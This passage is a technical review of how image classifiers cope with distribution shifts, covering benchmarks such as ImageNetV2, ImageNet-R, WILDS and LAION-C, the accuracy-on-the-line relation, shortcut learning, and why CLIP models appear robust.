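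ImageNetV2 is not an obvious place to look for such a gain, since its photographs were not deliberately blurred or made noisy. Models still score 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original ImageNet photographs, although people do about equally well on both. Part of this drop may come from statistical biases in how researchers built ImageNetV2. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues cite an analysis that found such biases and estimated that correcting for them would reduce the drop to 3.6 points.

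More training data helped slightly on several natural tests, but not in every case. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training set, or on fewer classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Adding more data of the same kind therefore seems to move a model along the line but not above it, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

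The worst-frame tests show why the researchers needed to measure relative robustness too. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, because adversarial training had made the networks much less accurate overall.

ImageNet-A behaves differently because it contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 therefore score close to chance. For more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The images are hard mainly for that ResNet-50 and weaker models, so progress on ImageNet-A is poor evidence of greater robustness.

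### Paintings, toys and blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the claim that methods designed for synthetic shifts do not help with natural ones, and collected new test sets to check it. Their ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, so these images differ greatly from the training data.

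An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes but 63.9 per cent of the renditions. With DeepAugment and AugMix, the figures were 8.0 and 53.2 per cent. The error on renditions fell by 10.7 points while the error on photographs hardly changed, so better general accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

Taori and colleagues confirmed this when they added ImageNet-R to their tests. Training with both methods gave an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among those that used methods other than adversarial training. The two research groups therefore agree on the ImageNet-R results and differ mainly over how much weight to give them relative to those on ImageNetV2 and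 ObjectNet, where DeepAugment gave no effective robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared real and synthetic blur more directly. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry", and kept 1,000 real photographs from 100 classes. The table compares errors on these photographs with average errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Error on synthetic blur (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
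|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Stylised images | 61 | 56.7 |
| Pretraining on about 21,000 ImageNet classes | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

The order of the methods is nearly the same in both columns, which supports using synthetic blur to choose between them. Synthetic blur is less reliable for predicting how much a method will help on real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by 7 on real blur, though this comparison is rough because the two test sets cover different classes. The last column is based on 1,000 photographs, so each figure in it has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

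Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a good stand-in for real-world corruptions. Their evidence covers only blur, because they did not test matching sets of real photographs with snow, fog or sensor noise.

### Which natural shifts the gains reach

The same methods helped little in two further tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. In one, networks learned to recognise 20 kinds of business from pictures of shop fronts taken in North America in 2019. A ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2 per cent on similar pictures, 28.6 per cent on pictures from an older camera and 56.7 per cent on pictures from France. On the French pictures, AugMix lowered the error to 55.4 per cent and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1 per cent. French buildings and shop signs look different from North American ones, and distorting pictures of North American shops does not reproduce those differences.

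The other test used pictures of clothes and changed the item's size, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the item was hidden. The score was mean average precision, where higher is better. AugMix raised the average score under these shifts from 55.1 to 57.3, but it also raised the in-distribution score from 77.6 to 80.4. Across the methods, gains under the shifts mostly matched in-distribution gains.

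One explanation for this mixed record is that corruption training helps when a natural shift damages the same cues as the corruptions. Synthetic and real blur both damage the fine local detail that networks such as ResNet-50 depend on. In a painting or a soft toy, brush strokes or cloth replace the animal's usual texture. French shop fronts still have sharp detail, but it is arranged differently from those in the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly conclude that some methods help with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with changes in geography.

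This explanation fits the results, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing them. They did not measure how far each natural shift was from the corruptions, whereas Mintun and colleagues measured that distance for pairs of synthetic alterations. The explanation also depends on a loose sense of resemblance. An embroidered goldfish does not look like a noisy photograph of a goldfish, so the two must be alike in which cues survive rather than in how they look.

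Tissue images offer some further support. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The dataset is one of ten in WILDS, a collection covering shifts that occur in practice. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, which changes colour and fine detail more than the arrangement of cells. Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation considerably reduced, but did not remove, the differences in how well models performed on images from a new hospital.

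### The near-linear relation between accuracies

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary models' accuracy after a shift can be predicted from their in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues examined this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy after the shift against its in-distribution accuracy, using the probit scale, which is similar to the logit. R², the measure of fit, is 1 if all the models lie exactly on a line.

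| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, photographs of wild animals | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
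| iWildCam-WILDS | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS, tissue images | New hospital | No clear line |

On CIFAR-10.2, model size, training length and the amount of training data moved models along the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the shifted one, but did not change the line itself. Such lines generally lay below equal accuracy on the two test sets, so models lost a predictable amount of accuracy under the shift.

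On Camelyon17, models with an in-distribution accuracy of 95 per cent had accuracies from 50 to 95 per cent at the new hospital, where 50 per cent is chance. Much of this variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. A developer who picked the best model on tissue from the original hospitals would have learned almost nothing about how well it would do at another hospital. Effective robustness does not help either, because there is no reliable β from which to calculate it.

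A high R² can also be misleading. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares ways of predicting accuracy after a shift, shows that a few very inaccurate models can produce a high R² even if the linear relationship among the others is weak. Miller and colleagues included both very weak and very strong models, which makes a good fit easier to get than it would be among the few strong models a developer might choose between.

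To explain why lines appear at all, Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs for each class form a round Gaussian cloud centred at y·μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w has an accuracy of

acc₁ = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the shift multiplies the class centres by a, moves them a distance b in a random direction Δ and multiplies the spread by c. The new accuracy is

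acc₂ = Φ( (a · w·μ + b · w·Δ) / (cσ‖w‖) )

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to w, so w·Δ is nearly zero. This leaves

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (a / c) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

which is a straight line on the probit scale with slope a/c. It is the same for every linear classifier, however it was trained. If a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with an accuracy of 90 per cent should get about 81.5 per cent right after the shift.

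The derivation also suggests when the line should fail. It assumes that the classifier has no information about Δ, but an attacker who knows w can choose the most damaging Δ, and pretraining on other data may give a model some information about the shift. It also assumes that the spread changes equally in all directions. Gaussian noise breaks this assumption for photographs, which vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

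Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the variety of camera angles in ImageNet could help models handle new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from above.

### Whether these tests can detect shortcuts

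In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not largely ignore shortcuts and concentrate on building better ordinary classifiers, as they could if higher in-distribution accuracy always brought higher accuracy after a shift. In their view, many popular test sets contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful, so they cannot show whether a model relies on one.

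In the earlier example of cats and dogs, shape is right 85 per cent of the time throughout, and texture 95 per cent of the time in training. Consider a family of classifiers that follow texture on a share s of the images and shape on the rest. Their in-distribution accuracy is 85 + 10s per cent. What happens after the shift depends on how reliable texture still is:

- if texture is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy is 85 + 5s per cent;
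- if texture is right 50 per cent of the time, accuracy is 85 − 35s per cent.

With the milder shift, classifiers that rely more on texture do better on both tests, so their accuracies lie on a rising line. With the stronger shift, the line falls, and the classifier with the best in-distribution accuracy does worst on the shifted test. A rising line therefore cannot show which models' reliance on texture would hurt them if texture became unreliable. Similarly, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a test is useful only if the misleading correlation reverses after the shift or becomes weak enough compared with the noise, in which case the two accuracies will not have a strong positive correlation.

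The satellite data may be an example. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, notes that the test images in FMoW-WILDS are several years newer than the training images but do not reverse the misleading correlations found in the training images. The R² of 0.984 could then mean that such correlations are harmless for this task, or only that about five years was too short a time to break them.

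The relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy after a shift can also change when the training labels contain mistakes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on satellite images and on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label. With few wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together on the digits, but with many, models that were more accurate in-distribution were less accurate after the shift. The accuracies rose together again if training stopped before the models memorised the wrong labels.

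Accuracy on shifted data can rise with in-distribution accuracy across a whole test set even when it falls on part of that set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an optimisation method to search standard test sets for images on which better in-distribution accuracy went with worse shifted accuracy. They found coherent groups of such images, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. Because the search selects for this pattern, it would find some images by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for large groups of images that share something recognisable.

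Shortcuts also affect attempts to predict accuracy without labels. When the usual linear relation between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets holds, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line, so a developer can use agreement to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when training data contain a misleading correlation, both relations bend into a moon shape, and agreement lies above accuracy. Models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes, so an estimate based on their agreement would be too high.

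Replacing the popular test sets with ones built around shortcuts would not settle which methods work. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared tests of this type and found that methods that do well on one often do poorly on another.

### Several shifts at once

Because real shifts are often mixtures, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied shifts in combination as well as singly. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, and trained more than 100,000 models. For 165 of the pairs, they selected training images so as to create up to three kinds of shift:

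- a misleading correlation, such as squares that are almost always red in training but not in the test;
- rare values, such as very few red objects of any shape;
- unseen values, such as blue objects that appear only in the test.

Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. Misleading correlations were the hardest kind of shift, and adding other shifts to them made almost no difference. This supports the concern that a test without such correlations leaves out the most damaging case.

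Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. The weak correlations Taori and colleagues found don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. Jeon and colleagues compared accuracy under shift without correcting for accuracy on unshifted data. The simple augmentation methods that did best, including AugMix, also improved accuracy when there was no shift. Part of the consistency may therefore come from higher overall accuracy, which effective robustness is meant to correct for.

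The other three pairs were the wildlife, satellite and tissue data from WILDS. The table gives average accuracy over the three.

| Model | Trained from scratch (%) | Pretrained on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 52.0 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.6 | 67.8 |

AugMix raised the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 by 6.5 points. Without pretraining, AugMix lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which is within the uncertainty of about 2 points on each figure. Switching to a pretrained ResNet-50 helped about as much as adding AugMix. An average over animals, satellite images and tumours is also a poor guide to accuracy on any one of them, so a hospital would need the figure for tissue alone.

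### Correlation across models and the effect of one method

The correlations from the 204 models show that a model chosen for its robustness to corruptions is only slightly more likely than other models to be robust to the natural shifts in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. They can mislead a developer who is deciding whether to add AugMix to a particular network, because a correlation across models can overstate or understate the effect of adding it.

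A method can have a large effect even when the correlation across models is low. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R is 0.35 for all the non-standard models, yet DeepAugment and AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points. The overall correlation is lower because other models gained robustness to corruptions in other ways or robustness on ImageNet-R for other reasons. A correlation can also be low because the models vary little. Nearly all the models that Taori and colleagues tested had an effective robustness between −1.4 and 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and random error weakens any correlation over such a narrow range.

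Robustness to a synthetic shift can correlate with robustness to a natural one without causing it. Of all the synthetic shifts, brightness in ImageNet-C's stored files had the strongest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, about the same as the −0.4 of a comparable network without this training. Some other factor, such as training on more varied data, may make models robust to both shifts.

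Groups of similar models can also create a correlation. On the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the correlation was 0.80 for JPEG compression but −0.64 for fog in the stored files. Adversarially trained models may account for much of this, since they resist small changes between frames but do very badly in fog. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 118 on fog, worse than AlexNet. The negative correlation doesn't show that training a network on foggy images makes it less steady on video.

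Better evidence about a method comes from training the same network with and without it, changing nothing else, and testing both on the natural shift in question. The comparisons on ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs come close to this. Their results apply only to similar shifts, since AugMix lowered error for the same type of network by 5.0 points on renditions but by only 1.3 on French shop fronts.

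## Web-scale training data and corruptions a model has already seen

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that did much better on shifted ImageNet tests than earlier networks of similar accuracy. CLIP learned from 400 million images and their captions. Captions are easier to collect in bulk than hand-made labels because so many are already online.

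Web-scale training uses hundreds of millions or billions of largely unfiltered items from the internet. ImageNet-C is meant to test how models cope with corruptions that are new to them, but a model trained this way may have already seen those corruptions.

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained so that an image's representation is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the closest. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels.

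Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection process, but OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6. The difference is much larger on renditions such as paintings and toys. According to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), a small CLIP model correctly classified 63.4 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 69.2 per cent of the renditions in ImageNet-R. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 76 per cent of the photographs but only 36 per cent of the renditions.

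### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness:

- the number of training images;
- the kind of images;
- learning from captions instead of class labels;
- using text prompts to classify images;
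- the contrastive objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

Earlier experiments had already given evidence against dataset size as the explanation for effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. For 94 per cent of these, the text included the name of the correct class. They trained one image network with the captions, using CLIP's objective, and another of the same kind with the class labels.

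On most of the shifted tests, both networks fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. But the network trained on captions classified only 31.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the comparison depends on the line continuing in the same way at higher accuracies.

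A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11 per cent of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network had no language model, but it was almost as accurate as CLIP trained on all the captions. It got 35.7 per cent right on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP. The two also had similar effective robustness.

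The results did not support the last two explanations either. In more than a hundred tests with different prompts, some of which contained random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell. The same thing happens when a model replaces some of its answers with guesses. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse training images. Their experiments give stronger evidence for the role of the images than for the role of diversity. Changing the images from ImageNet to YFCC-15M raised robustness, but these datasets differ in many ways besides diversity, including how much they resemble the test sets.

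### Removing near matches to the test images

OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, to study overlap between training data and the tests. They measured the similarity s of two images as the cosine of the angle between their representations in a trained CLIP model.

About 3.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04 per cent had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly classified 35 per cent of the sketches with nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69 per cent of those with a duplicate there. This correlation does not prove that the duplicates helped, since ordinary-looking sketches may be easier to recognise and more common online.

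The researchers therefore removed the near matches and trained CLIP again from scratch. They started with 201 million images, made up of LAION without its internal duplicates and ImageNet's own training set. For each test image t, they removed every web image x for which

s(t, x) > the largest s(t, z) over all ImageNet training images z

After this, no web image was more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was. The table shows the percentage of images each version of CLIP classified correctly.

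| Near matches removed for | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Six tests together | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A standard ImageNet model that is 68.3 per cent accurate on photographs would get only about 14 per cent of the sketches right. Removing the near matches reduced CLIP's lead over such a model from about 36 points to about 31, so they explain only about a seventh of it.

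The removal still left millions of other sketches in the training data. A sketch of a dog was removed if it closely resembled a test image, but sketches of cats could stay. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that CLIP may combine what it learns from sketches of cats with what it learns from photographs of dogs. This would be a visual form of compositional generalisation, similar to understanding "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "run twice". It would not show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen.

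### Removing a whole style

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove every rendition, whatever it showed. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand, counting those with realistic fine texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures such as collages as ambiguous. They used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers to sort the whole dataset, with a threshold strict enough that 98 per cent of the validation images placed in each chosen category belonged there.

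By this strict measure, at least 7.9 per cent of the web images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with 0.4 per cent of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 dataset with near matches removed for all six tests still contained about 12 million renditions. The training data therefore still included most of the style that the tests were supposed to introduce as new.

In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural, the 57 million images that the classifier accepted as natural. These models did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that training examples of the same style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles. "Illusion" is a little strong, because they also found that training on one kind of image helped somewhat with the other.

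On a separate test set, 95 per cent of the images the filter accepted were natural. At that rate, LAION-Natural would contain nearly 3 million images that are not natural, though many of these may be borderline cases. Any renditions among them would make CLIP look better at handling an unseen style than it is.

The two studies are compatible because they removed different images from the training data. Near copies of the test images matter little, but other images in the same style matter a good deal. The same could be true of corruptions. Blurred photographs of streets and birthday parties might help a model recognise a blurred toucan, even if it had never seen one.

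### A baseline for models with different training data

Effective robustness depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. The usual calculation uses ImageNet's own test set, which matches the training data of a network trained on ImageNet but comes from a somewhat different distribution than CLIP's, so it doesn't compare the two kinds of model on equal terms.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the in-distribution test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was made from YFCC images. Each group scored lower on the other group's data, which lowered the ImageNetV2 accuracy expected of it and so made it look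 more robust.

Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both in-distribution scores. If x is a model's accuracy on the first test set and y its accuracy on the second, the expected accuracy β is given by

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

The numbers w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting a plane to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Effective robustness is again a model's actual accuracy on the shifted data minus β.

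Suppose that w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and b is 0. A model trained on ImageNet that scores 70 per cent on ImageNet and 40 per cent on web images would be expected to score about 55.5 per cent after the shift. A web-trained model that scores 50 per cent on ImageNet and 60 per cent on web images would be expected to score about 55.1 per cent. If both actually scored 55 per cent, they would be almost equally robust under the new method, but the web-trained model would look much more robust under a baseline that used only ImageNet.

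The next table shows the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION images.

| Shifted test | Baseline from ImageNet only | Baseline from ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The fit also improved. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982, so two ordinary scores accounted for almost all of the variation between models.

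Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once the baseline covers both kinds of training data. CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings can still be real, and it matters to someone who needs to classify drawings. A test set made from web images may itself contain sketches and paintings, so the new baseline can correct for the exposure that makes CLIP useful on them.

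Larger CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded but did not use to fit the plane also retained some advantage. On ImageNet-R, the effective robustness of those trained on LAION fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points. Using the method requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which many developers keep secret.

### LAION-C's six distortions

Li and colleagues argue that web-trained models have already been exposed to ImageNet-C's corruptions, so they designed LAION-C with six distortions that are rare even on the web. A program applies each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 from each of 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair, which gives 131,040 images.

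To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, they fine-tuned a large CLIP-pretrained vision transformer on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. The table gives its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the five intensities.

| Distortion | Change from the mildest to the strongest setting | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces the image with a grid of other photographs in matching colours, from 4 by 4 to 28 by 28 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
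| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured strokes, in 224 down to 60 columns | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts 4 to 20 blocks sideways and separates the colours by 4 to 20 pixels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares by increasing amounts | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs | 24.6 | 67.4 |

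The figures for geometric shapes and stickers are less certain than the others. Li and colleagues also list accuracy at each intensity, and those lists imply averages before fine-tuning of about 12 per cent for geometric shapes and 45 per cent for stickers, instead of 64.4 and 24.6. Both sets of figures still show a large improvement after fine-tuning.

### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They searched LAION for terms related to ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed images. These examples show that web-trained models have seen such corruptions, but not how often. Some of LAION-C's distortions must also occur online, since Li and colleagues based its glitched images on a public program for making such pictures.

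Their second argument is that models find LAION-C harder. Most of the models they tested did well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their accuracy on LAION-C was lower and varied much more. However, a test can be hard even if models have seen its distortions before. Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged current models, and tuned the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. At that intensity, stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object. Even after training on stickers, the reference model got only 14.3 per cent of those images right, so much of the difficulty at that level comes from lost information.

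The improvement after fine-tuning is better evidence that the model was unfamiliar with images made of vertical lines. If it had already learned to handle them, fine-tuning would probably not have raised its accuracy from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent. The same experiment on ImageNet-C would show whether the model has less to learn from those corruptions.

The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the mean and spread of their features in a trained network:

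FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of each set's features and Σ is their covariance. With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Unlike difficulty, this distance does not depend on a classifier's accuracy. But it compares whole collections, and a web dataset could contain millions of mosaics without its average changing much. Counting close matches to individual test images, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for sketches, would be a more direct check.

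Together, the arguments make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, though they do not show that any of its distortions is entirely new. The two benchmarks also rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.66, so the benchmarks put about 83 per cent of model pairs in the same order. Progress on ImageNet-C therefore seems to reflect more than exposure to its particular corruptions, although better general object recognition would also produce similar rankings.

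Web-scale training did not guarantee a high score on LAION-C. The smallest CLIP-pretrained transformer with detailed results averaged 36.4 per cent. EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, scored 33.2 per cent, and a transformer pretrained on ImageNet's larger labelled collection scored 47.1 per cent. These networks differ in design as well as data, but a model can evidently handle some unusual distortions without training on billions of web images.

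### People and models on the same images

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, a person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they would not learn the test distortions in advance. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
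|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models were about level with the best people on the first three distortions and far ahead on the other three. Each person worked on two distortions, which comes to about six people per distortion and 300 images each, so a score near 55 per cent has a standard error of almost 3 points. Small differences therefore mean little, but the leads of 18 to 41 points on the last three distortions are much too large to be due to chance.

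The model EVA-G had the highest overall average, 67.5 per cent, compared with 55.2 for the best people. GPT-4o scored 54.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 on a sample of the images. Both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest multimodal models of 2026 can do.

High accuracy does not mean that models recognise objects as people do. Li and colleagues measured whether they missed the same images, using a score called error consistency:

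κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are either both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of images right and a person 50 per cent. By chance, they would both be right on 35 per cent and both wrong on 15 per cent, so p_e is 0.5. If they match on 65 per cent, κ is 0.3. A value of 1 would mean they missed exactly the same images.

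The measured values were no higher than about 0.45. One likely reason is that models use parts of the background that people ignore. When stickers cover most of the object, a strip of water might be enough for a model to guess "boat". This cue helps on this test but could become a shortcut elsewhere.

Two people would not miss exactly the same images either. Only one person viewed each image, so the experiment cannot show how well people would agree with each other, and it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is specific to machines.

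### Gaussian noise and preprocessing

CLIP models do well on new styles but not equally well on every corruption. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and tested 1,174 pretrained models. They compared eight transformers of the same size, four pretrained with CLIP and four with ordinary labels, all of which had also trained on ImageNet. Under noise, the four CLIP models fell by 74 to 158 places in the ranking, while the other four rose by 65 to 375.

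One CLIP model's accuracy fell from 85.3 per cent on clean images to 67.1 per cent on corrupted ones, while that of a model with ordinary pretraining fell from 85.1 to 74.5. The CLIP models still ranked in the top third, so they were weak only relative to their clean accuracy.

Kim and colleagues trace much of this to preprocessing. Before an image enters a network, a program subtracts a fixed mean from each colour value and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. That standard deviation is about 0.27 for CLIP and 0.5 for the other models, so noise of 0.1 becomes about 0.37 in CLIP's input and 0.2 in theirs. If the networks were otherwise equally sensitive, the upper limit on how far noise could change the output would be up to 1.91 times higher for CLIP.

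This limit alone is not an explanation, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges the picture as much as the noise, and a network could compensate with smaller weights in its first layer. Stronger evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who fine-tuned several transformers to recognise cat and dog breeds, using different constants for the same network. The table gives accuracy on noisy test photographs.

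| Pretraining | CLIP's constants (%) | The other models' constants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on OpenAI's data | 70.2 | 77.3 |
| CLIP on two billion LAION images | 54.0 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary labels, ImageNet only | 88.2 | 89.2 |

Changing the constants helped both CLIP models, the second by more than 20 points. But both remained well behind the network trained on ImageNet labels, even when that network used CLIP's constants. Preprocessing therefore explains part of the weakness, and other differences in training probably explain the rest.

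### Curation and volume

If exposure to varied images makes models robust, training on more images might help. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured each model's failure rate, the share of images it classified correctly at first but got wrong after they were altered. The alterations included ImageNet-C's corruptions, colour changes and overlaid patterns.

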